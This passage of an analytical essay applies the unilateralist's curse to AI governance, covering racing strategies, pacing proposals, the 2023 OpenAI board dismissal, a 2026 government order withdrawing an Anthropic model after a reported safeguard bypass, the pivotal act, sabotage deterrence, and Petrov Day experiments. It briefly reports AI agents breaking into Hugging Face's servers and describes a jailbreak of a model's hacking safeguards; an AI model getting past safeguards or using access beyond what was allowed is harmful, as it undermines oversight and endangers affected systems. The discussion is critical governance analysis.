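Under Plan C, as Buterin describes it, the careful companies race to widen their lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, put everything into making one AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. He thinks this amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for America to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". Alexander once argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, meaning that it works better for people who are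 right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin turns this argument against him and counts racing with violence, since a company that is wrong about its own virtue can race just as fast as one that is right.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when companies judge their own trustworthiness rather than whether a particular action is wise. If five companies each make this judgment with some error, the one that overestimates itself most will feel most entitled to race.

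In a reply on X, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he too favours bargains in which everyone wins. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, which he accepts might fail. But he doesn't think people who have tried for a bargain and failed should press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

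Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. The government would be foolish to welcome the second group.

The two sets of analogies differ on whether the careful company's own AI is a threat to everyone. Ukraine's army protects Ukraine and doesn't endanger the world by existing, whereas a coup is dangerous whoever carries it out. Alexander's comparison is better if a careful developer would cut the risk from 20% to 2%, and Pace's is better if it would cut the risk only to 18%. Nobody can measure these risks well yet, and the people with the most information about them work for the companies.

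### Attempts to decide together

Everyone in this dispute would prefer a joint decision, and so would many of the companies' own staff. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it.

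One signatory, John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the letter raises trust, because each company learns that senior people at its rivals would also like to be able to stop, but it does not improve detection.

Amodei (2026) took up that problem in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He proposed three steps:

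1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check what it is really doing. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
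3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the most useful one for a company to take alone. The company loses little if nobody follows, and the step lets other companies see a later pause, which they would need to do to match it. Amodei wants companies to pace themselves rather than halt, taking long enough over safeguards for outsiders to confirm that they work. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

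In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, and a government power to block dangerous training or releases. He wants Anthropic to set an example that rivals must match to attract staff and customers, and says its strategy is not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI (Plan C, as Buterin describes it). He admits that setting an example works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

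The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and stresses that they are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
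| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also delayed one large training run by six weeks. The group estimates that this puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continued.

Critics suspect that the plans serve Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him before of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules they are under to their own advantage. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slows everyone equally would keep the leader in front. In his September essay, Amodei even counts it as an advantage that developers would not lose their commercial position under coordinated pacing.

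The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some rules more than others. Compulsory audits cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so they favour the leaders. A waiting period for unusually capable models affects whoever is ahead first and gives rivals time to catch up. It also matters who makes the decisions. Lifland expects government rulings on dangerous models to be contentious and sees huge problems with them, but still prefers them to companies judging the risks of their own products.

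A joint decision among American companies would still be a solo one to the rest of the world. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's conditional pause applied to a country, and it has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to decide when the talks have failed, on ambiguous evidence and with a rival catching up.

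## Intervening to stop or steer an AI developer

A company that pauses leaves its rivals free to continue, but some people can impose an outcome on a developer without its consent. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, a government can order a product off the market, and a saboteur can wreck a data centre. A legal right to act doesn't improve the judgment behind the action, and a board or ministry that has this right may still have heard too few views.

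### Four directors dismiss Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

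Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the four had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, heard about the firing minutes before the public did.

The decision lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk, so they had a financial interest in the outcome. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The remaining directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, but they would have been left with almost no staff. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

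The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the episode for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns, and had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

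More came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift towards profit went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ reported. According to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, Toner named Sutskever's decision to confide in her as a starting point. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, report that she cited a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman spoke of misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's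 *Live updates*, but those claims didn't depend on whether the four directors had been right.

The testimony makes the directors' reasons look more substantial than their brief announcement did. WilmerHale had found that a loss of trust, not a worry about product safety, led to the dismissal. McCauley's testimony connects the two, since directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, she had come to doubt that the board was exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

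The procedure still looks poor. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his memo to the directors had come from Murati, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Suppose that, before the directors judge it, a dismissal is as likely to be right as wrong, and that each director judges correctly 80% of the time. If four directors judge independently and all favour dismissal, the dismissal is 99.6% likely to be right. If all four rely on the same file, their agreement adds no evidence, and the dismissal is only 80% likely to be right.

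The directors had a real reason for secrecy, since an inquiry might have warned Altman. But Sutskever had been collecting evidence for a year, probably long enough for an outside lawyer to check it in confidence. The failure also weakened the board's future power, because three of the four people who had been willing to use it had left the board.

### The order that withdrew two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos 5 model with strong safeguards against hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department forced it to withdraw both.

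The order began with a flaw report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

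On Friday 12 June, about six officials joined calls with Amodei. They had asked the National Security Agency to review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient, Digital Today reported. They wanted Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and a source close to the company said it had 90 minutes. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the models without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone.

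The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic benefits from this account and chose Moussouris as a reader, but other laboratories can check its results on the models it listed.

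David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, defended the order, saying the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and accusing Anthropic of putting its product before safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Officials may also have suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though the evidence for this was unclear (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

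The officials' caution was reasonable in one respect. They had about a day to judge a model with exceptional hacking skills. If a major attack would do 200 times as much harm as withdrawing the model for three weeks, withdrawal would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.5% chance of preventing such an attack. That argument supports a short suspension while experts check the report, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave no details of the threat, which left Anthropic unable to answer it properly.

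The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to say how much the nineteen days reduced the risk.

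Critics dispute the order's legal basis as well as the evidence for it. Commerce often sends companies private letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries but covered foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending a model a question and getting an answer counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible on its face. The government did not impose similar controls on other companies' models, although EFF, a digital rights group, argues that some had similar offensive abilities. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*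 (2026).

The lasting damage may be that companies become more reluctant to disclose problems. Amazon had followed coordinated disclosure practice by telling the developer first. If a private report can now take a product off the market, companies will hesitate to write one or to admit that they have received one. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) makes a similar point and criticizes the private settlement for leaving no published standard for the next case. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government reportedly finished a framework for reviewing new models in August but had not published it by mid-October.

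### When a state is the lone actor

Several agencies took part in the June decision, so no official acted alone. But the agencies all relied on the same report and belonged to an administration already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence for the decision than agreement among several independent reviewers would have been.

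The order also cut off people who had no say in it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. For them, the United States was much like the nation that sprays aerosols, which may act lawfully at home while changing the weather for everyone else. A state acts alone, in the relevant sense, when its decision binds people outside it and no independent body can review the decision before it takes effect.

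The usual form of the curse hardly applies here. Very few governments can withdraw an American model worldwide, so the risk of a mistaken order doesn't grow much with the number of states. The danger is that a single government misjudges the situation, and the best protection is a second judgment from someone with different evidence.

Governments can also fail by doing nothing. According to Axios' source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government raised no objection. A review in May would not have disrupted users, but by 12 June hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

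### The pivotal act

Some AI researchers have discussed a far more drastic intervention, the pivotal act, in which one group uses advanced AI to prevent all others from building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that once one group can build dangerously powerful AI, others will soon be able to as well. A careful group can't prevent catastrophe just by being careful, because a careless group will cause it a little later. Yudkowsky expects persuasion and regulation to be too slow, so the careful group would have to use its AI to stop the others. His example, which he doesn't offer as an actual plan, is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips.

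That April, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had published an essay arguing against even intending such an act, because the intention does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Other developers and governments would have good reason to treat the group as hostile, so they would share less with it and might race to get ahead of it. Members of the group would also trust each other less, since they would be seeking enormous power and would have to agree on who would use it and how.

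Critch also thinks that even if the world needs a way to stop reckless developers, it doesn't follow that one group must do it alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts. This takes more coordination, but he thinks it may be more practicable and involve less extreme risks. According to one reader's paraphrase in the comments on Critch's post, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", would also need measures far outside what politicians now accept.

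Yudkowsky's objection has some force, because slow institutions can do little about a fast danger. But the curse is a serious problem for his argument. A group could attempt a pivotal act only if it believed its own AI was safe enough to trust with the power to overrule everyone else. If five groups assess their systems separately and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so. That group would attempt the act with an unsafe AI, and might cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent.

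### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, assume that states would sabotage a rival's superintelligent AI project rather than let it succeed. A state that alone controlled such an AI could dominate the others, and one that lost control of it could destroy them. Since every state knows its rivals would do this, none should try for a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

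The proposal is appealing because a state doesn't have to trust a rival's promises if it can see the rival's project and threaten it. The threat might also help enforce a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what would provoke them, so that a dispute doesn't grow into a war.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a state acting against an AI developer would strike first, based on its estimate of what a project might become. Ordinary and dangerous training runs may look much alike from outside, and a developer can improve its methods without building anything visible.

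The threat also gives every capable state a veto over the others' projects, so the most alarmed state decides whether a project continues. If three states each have a 5% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 14% in any year and 79% over ten years. Clearer rules and inspections would lower these risks, but they require some of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace.

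### Why campaigners reject force by individuals

Groups that want to halt AI development reject violence by individuals. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty, forbids it at its protests. Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, but the group is committed to non-violence. In November 2025 it announced that it had expelled a member who had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence. It also said it had warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers.

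Campaigners oppose attacks on AI developers because an attack could kill or injure people and would make the public less willing to listen to others who share the attacker's fears. They argue that it wouldn't stop AI development either, because other teams would continue and the company would rebuild. Yudkowsky also opposes attacks by individuals, although he wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks an international ban. He distinguishes a state enforcing a known law from a person acting on a private judgment.

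The unilateralist's curse is another reason for an absolute rule against violence. If 10,000 people were frightened enough to consider violence and each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of going ahead, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Advice to act only when very sure wouldn't help, because the person who acts is likely to be the one most sure of a mistaken belief. An absolute rule doesn't depend on that person's judgment of the danger.

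### What a justified intervention should show

Anyone who intervenes should be able to show that they have the authority to act, that they consulted others, and that the intervention is proportionate and reversible. These requirements still apply in an emergency, though there is less time to meet them.

| What to show | When there is time | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A public rule that gives this body this power | A power whose limits legislators or members set beforehand |
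| Consultation | An answer from the developer, and a review by people who haven't relied on the same evidence | The same within days of acting |
| Proportion | A comparison with what people could already do, and the smallest step that would prevent the harm | A temporary limit on the dangerous function, or on the whole product if that is impossible |
| A way back | Stated conditions for ending the measure, and someone independent to judge them | An expiry date, with new evidence required for renewal |

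The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules of this kind for the American government. Officials would publish their criteria, and companies could appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which they would send to Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The government could still act immediately against a real threat, but people who weren't part of the decision would soon see its reasons.

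A secret pivotal act can't pass these tests, since nobody has authorised it and it is meant to be permanent. Sabotage between states might pass some of them under a treaty with inspections and agreed limits. OpenAI's directors could have come closer to passing them by putting Altman on leave while outside lawyers checked the evidence and heard his answer. He might have rallied the staff just as fast, but the directors would have been asking employees to wait for a finding rather than accept one they hadn't seen.

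## How much deference a community should expect

Checks on solo action work only if people will sometimes defer to a group they think is mistaken. Many people who work on AI risk first learned of the unilateralist's curse on LessWrong or through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Both communities also admire people who act when everyone else is wrong, and their members have argued for years about when to defer.

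### Heroic responsibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, popularised heroic responsibility, the ideal of holding yourself answerable for the outcome whatever your role or instructions. In his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, where the idea comes from, Hermione thinks the responsible way to deal with bullies is to tell a teacher. Harry answers that her job isn't finished until the other girls are permanently safe, and that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He accepts neither the school rules nor somebody else being in charge as an excuse. LessWrong's page on *Heroic responsibility* defines it as getting the job done without shifting any of the responsibility on to others.

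This ideal answers the volunteer's dilemma well. If ten employees notice a dangerous flaw and each holds herself answerable for it, none of them leaves the report to a colleague or stops caring once she has sent an email. But the ideal doesn't help anyone judge whether a step is good, and a hero who thinks the others' refusal to act doesn't excuse her own inaction is following the naive rule.

Some LessWrong readers interpret heroic responsibility more cautiously. One commented that if stopping the people around you would do more harm than good, it requires you to keep quiet and watch them make mistakes. On this reading, a hero has to allow for the unilateralist's curse because it affects the outcome. That is probably the better reading, but Harry's speech contains nothing like it, and someone who has just decided to be a hero is in a poor position to notice that they are the most optimistic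 person in the group.

### When to trust your own analysis

Yudkowsky made a fuller case for independent judgment in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the book's question as when, if ever, you can justifiably act as if you know better than the leading experts.

The book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, discusses the Bank of Japan, which some economics bloggers accused of creating too little money. A humble outsider might assume that the bank had good reasons, such as the country's ageing population or its large public debt. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of argument, which he calls "modest epistemology". Anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit from it, so an outsider who disagrees with the stock market is probably wrong. But nobody gets rich by correcting a central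 bank, so its mistakes can last for years. He advises people to look at the incentives in each case instead of deciding beforehand to be humble or bold.

He does sometimes defer. In the same book he recalls a disagreement with his colleague Anna Salamon over how to teach people to ignore money and effort they have already spent. She wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened, but he spent two months helping write a script, which failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. An outsider would have trusted him over her at the time, because he had a more impressive record of teaching such skills.

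He mainly objects to rules that make people ignore what they know about themselves. If everyone who thinks they reason unusually well must assume they are no better than the average person who thinks so, a superintelligent AI would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since so many of those who have believed themselves vastly superhuman were.

### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, who later asked whether the horsepox work was a case of the curse, comes close to the opposite view in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other person equally good at judging the question.

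In one example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have already heard each other's arguments. A bystander who knew only this would settle on 60%. Adam has no more reason to favour his own view than the bystander does, so he should settle on 60% too.

Lewis argues that mavericks are wrong more often than they are right, although people often cite those who turned out to be right as a reason not to defer. His impression, which is not based on a count, is that even the contrarians with the best reputations beat chance but still fail more often than they succeed. He admits that it can be hard to tell whom to defer to. In the early 1940s, for example, experts on explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was possible, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew better.

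Deference also has a drawback that grows as more people defer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, one person after another. Each person's guess blended their own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more people relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

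Deference can make a crowd's average guess much less accurate. If nobody defers, the typical error of the average of 100 independent guesses is 10% of one person's typical error. If each person gives half the weight to the average of the earlier guesses, that rises to 15%, and if they give it four fifths, it rises to 44%, because the first few guesses keep influencing the later ones.

Lewis's solution is for people to keep two estimates. Adam's estimate "by my lights" is 80%, and his estimate "all things considered" is 60%. He should tell others the first and act on the second. Suppose Beatrice instead announces her adjusted 60% rather than her original 40%, and a third equal, Charlie, privately thinks the chance is 40%. Charlie will average 80, 60 and 40 and get 60%, although the three original opinions average 53%. His average is higher because it counts Adam's view one and a half times.

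### Thinking independently and deciding together

People can avoid much of the conflict between independent thinking and deference by keeping two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also weighs other people's views. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues publicly for his own theories but says that anyone made dictator should carry out the consensus policy. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, summarized the idea as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Yudkowsky likewise needed nobody's permission to hold an opinion of the Bank of Japan, and his opinion did not change Japan's money supply.

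Yudkowsky and Lewis would still disagree about how far a person should lower an estimate before acting on it. Lewis would count the opinion of every equally capable judge. Yudkowsky might say that he had already considered the others' arguments and found them bad. That answer is sometimes right, but in a unilateralist situation the person who gives it is more likely than the others to be mistaken. It is therefore a weak reason for taking an irreversible step.

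Guidance within effective altruism mostly concerns harm that well-meaning people do by accident. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* warns that advocates for AI systems could provoke an "immune response" by acting badly or too early, which would make later campaigns harder. Early entrants to a small field can spoil it for later ones, and newcomers may not know enough to see the risk.

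But a norm against acting alone can easily spread to things that don't need it. In a discussion of *Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person argued that defying a consensus makes you more likely to be wrong but makes your work more valuable if you are right. Someone replied with the example of a pilot considering a new way to land a plane. Both have a point, because a researcher with an odd theory risks mainly her own time, so the possible gain can justify a small chance of success, whereas the pilot's passengers would die if the idea failed.

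### The historical objection

Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle looks bad when applied to the past. Progress often came from mavericks who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to suppress them, so they concede it isn't clear that universal conformity would have done more good than harm. In the 2013 version of their paper, they noted that the principle could seem to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

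*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Its other examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. People already face strong pressure not to act alone, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and the post treats a principle of conformity as one more obstacle to progress. It also claims that people understand the harms well in dangerous areas such as weapons technology, and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor there. The hydrogen bomb article is a counterexample, because *The Progressive* published it for the public's sake.

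The heroes on the list mostly weren't in unilateralist situations. As one commenter pointed out, the Church didn't share Galileo's values. Slaveholders and Nazis didn't share Tubman's and Schindler's values, so their opposition was no evidence that the rescues were wrong. Semmelweis could try handwashing in one clinic and stop if it didn't work. None of these people had to overrule well-meaning colleagues to take a step that would be disastrous if they were mistaken.

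The list also leaves out the failures, which may have been more common but less memorable. One commenter, trying to think of older technology that had let one person change history, came up with only assassins' weapons, and regretted every killing that came to mind. Others argued that new technology makes solo mistakes permanent, and someone replied that people in every age could have said the same. That reply is a fair warning against panic, but some inventions cannot be recalled once they spread.

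Ellsberg is the hardest case, because his leak of the Pentagon Papers was irreversible and most of his colleagues were supposed to be serving the same public. Still, the curse gave him little reason to doubt himself. Suppose 100 other officials had read the papers, each with a 75% chance, like Ellsberg, of judging correctly whether a leak would do good. Suppose also that fear of prison would stop 99 in 100 of those who favoured one. Their silence would then lower the odds that leaking would do good only from 3 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. Ellsberg also took the papers to senators before the press, and held back the volumes on peace negotiations. But any leaker can claim that colleagues are silent out of fear, so the claim needs support, such as colleagues who agree in private.

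Bostrom and colleagues also reply that even if solo action has been good on balance, the curse may have helped only by offsetting too much deference to authority. They suggest that this was true of scholars before the Enlightenment. Scientists now win prizes for being original and for being first, so the curse may be a bigger danger in science than ever before.

People may still conform too much. Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, wonders whether human instinct already corrects for the curse, in which case a deliberate rule would make people conform too much. The experiments in *It Only Takes One* suggest otherwise, since participants acted alone too often overall. But they had no boss to fear, and conformity varies from group to group. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) presents a model in which the same desire for approval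 can sustain either a questioning culture or a trap in which nobody dissents, even if no member dislikes dissent. So advice to defer more would help some groups and harm others.

### Petrov Day

In 2019, LessWrong's staff began testing members' restraint with a game that gives selected users the power to take down the site's front page for a day. The game marks 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre and the system reported five American missiles. His job was to report an attack to his superiors, but he correctly called it a false alarm. The community has celebrated the date since 2007.

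| Year | Who could act alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 users with personal codes | Nobody used a real code |
| 2020 | 270 users with personal codes | One user entered his code and the page went down |
| 2021 | 100 users from LessWrong and 100 from the Effective Altruism Forum | Nobody used a code |
| 2024 | Ten players acting as generals on two sides | Nobody launched |

*Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 entered made-up or copied codes. One recipient of a real code found it in a spam folder after the deadline. Another considered selling his code and giving the money to a good cause, reasoning close to the kind that leads to the curse, but others talked him out of it.

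The 2020 launch was the result of a trick. The organiser, Ben Pace, had emailed 270 users to say he was trusting them not to use their codes. One of them asked on Facebook for arguments for and against pressing the button. An account called "petrov_day_admin_account" then messaged him on LessWrong. The sender told him that he was in a special group of 30, and that the site would go down unless five of them entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his code seven minutes later. The sender had also written to a real administrator, who could have exposed the trick.

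In the comments on *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020), the user said he had thought it was just a game and that he hadn't chosen to play. An administrator replied that he was disappointed, because the exercise was meant to show that people could be trusted. Others blamed the organisers for building a button they didn't want anyone to press.

Participants also disagreed about what Petrov had done. Some admired him for disobeying. They argued that he ignored his orders and risked his career, while the exercise rewarded people for doing as they were told. Others cared more that he didn't take the destructive step. Both descriptions are accurate. A warning had to pass through several people before anyone launched, and any of them could stop it, so Petrov's decision was a case of unilateral blocking. He also had good evidence that the alarm was false, because the satellite system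 was new, ground radar hadn't confirmed the missiles, and a real first strike would have involved far more than five.

*Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) sensibly concludes from this that people should use their own judgment to avoid destructive actions but shouldn't rely on it alone to take them. The organiser also rejects the broader idea that nobody should act on their own authority, which would have prevented the staff from creating the exercise.

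That organiser considered 2021 a failure even though nobody used a code. Only 70 of the 100 people from the Effective Altruism Forum and 30 of the 100 from LessWrong had opened the email. The invitation could be mistaken for a murder-mystery game, and people who objected to the ritual had no good way to refuse. The other forum's account, *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), reports that some people loved the activity and others sharply criticised it.

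The results prove very little about real unilateralist situations. Pressing the button had almost no public benefit to weigh against the harm, so the decision was not difficult, and the organisers could name anyone who pressed it. Somebody suggested attaching a $10,000 donation to each launch, which would have created a real dilemma. A member of the effective altruism community ran a separate game with real donations to two charities at stake, and one player destroyed a donation.

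The groups were also too small to show whether the community became more or less trustworthy. If each person who saw a code had a one in 500 chance of using it, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 125 launched, a 42% chance that at least one of the 270 did, and an 82% chance that none of the 100 who opened the email in 2021 did. The same rate could easily have produced all three results. The organisers hoped to find 1,000 people who would leave the button alone, but at that rate there is an 86% chance that at least one person in a group that size would press it.

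The 2020 launch illustrates a security risk. The curse usually depends on one person happening to make a large mistake, but a dishonest outsider can search for someone who will make one. If one in 100 recipients would believe a false message like the one sent in 2020, sending it to all 270 would have a 93% chance of fooling at least one of them.

Later versions gave people more reason to act. In 2023 the staff asked users to choose the most important virtue of Petrov Day, then offered some of them the power to choose the next year's theme alone. At least two accepted. In 2024 the generals earned rewards for launching, but they promised each other early on to admit to any launch. Pace describes a near miss in his part of the *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold and Pace, 2024). One of the two players in Petrov's role had left instructions to report an attack if the missile count exceeded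 a certain level. The staff later calculated that this had about a 40% chance of producing a false alarm, but the staff had skipped that round because the site had crashed.

The organisers still disagree about the lesson. Arnold thinks it is the ability to grasp a confusing, high-stakes situation quickly. Pace thinks it is taking ultimate responsibility for your actions, including things nobody asked of you, which is close to heroic responsibility. He believes an organisation full of such people would behave ethically because each would examine what they were asked to do. That protects well against terrible orders, but if every member can also act alone, the organisation needs some way to decide together.

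### Deference and independence in 2025 and 2026

Some recent evidence suggests that the community deferred too much. In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, Mowshowitz discusses Yudkowsky's account of meeting Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young researcher. Aschenbrenner asked why Yudkowsky didn't move his forecast towards those of the smart people who expected human-level AI much later. Yudkowsky said he didn't consider them his equals at judging the question, and Aschenbrenner walked away.

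The people in question included staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, who expected such AI around 2050. Yudkowsky blames groupthink. To disagree, a junior person had to believe they were a better judge than people they admired, which felt rude. Many forecasters, including Aschenbrenner, have since moved their dates much earlier. Yudkowsky is telling a story in which he was right, and one good forecast doesn't show that he usually is. But his account matches a complaint Lewis made in 2017, that effective altruists were overconfident towards outside experts and far too deferential to a few of their own leaders.

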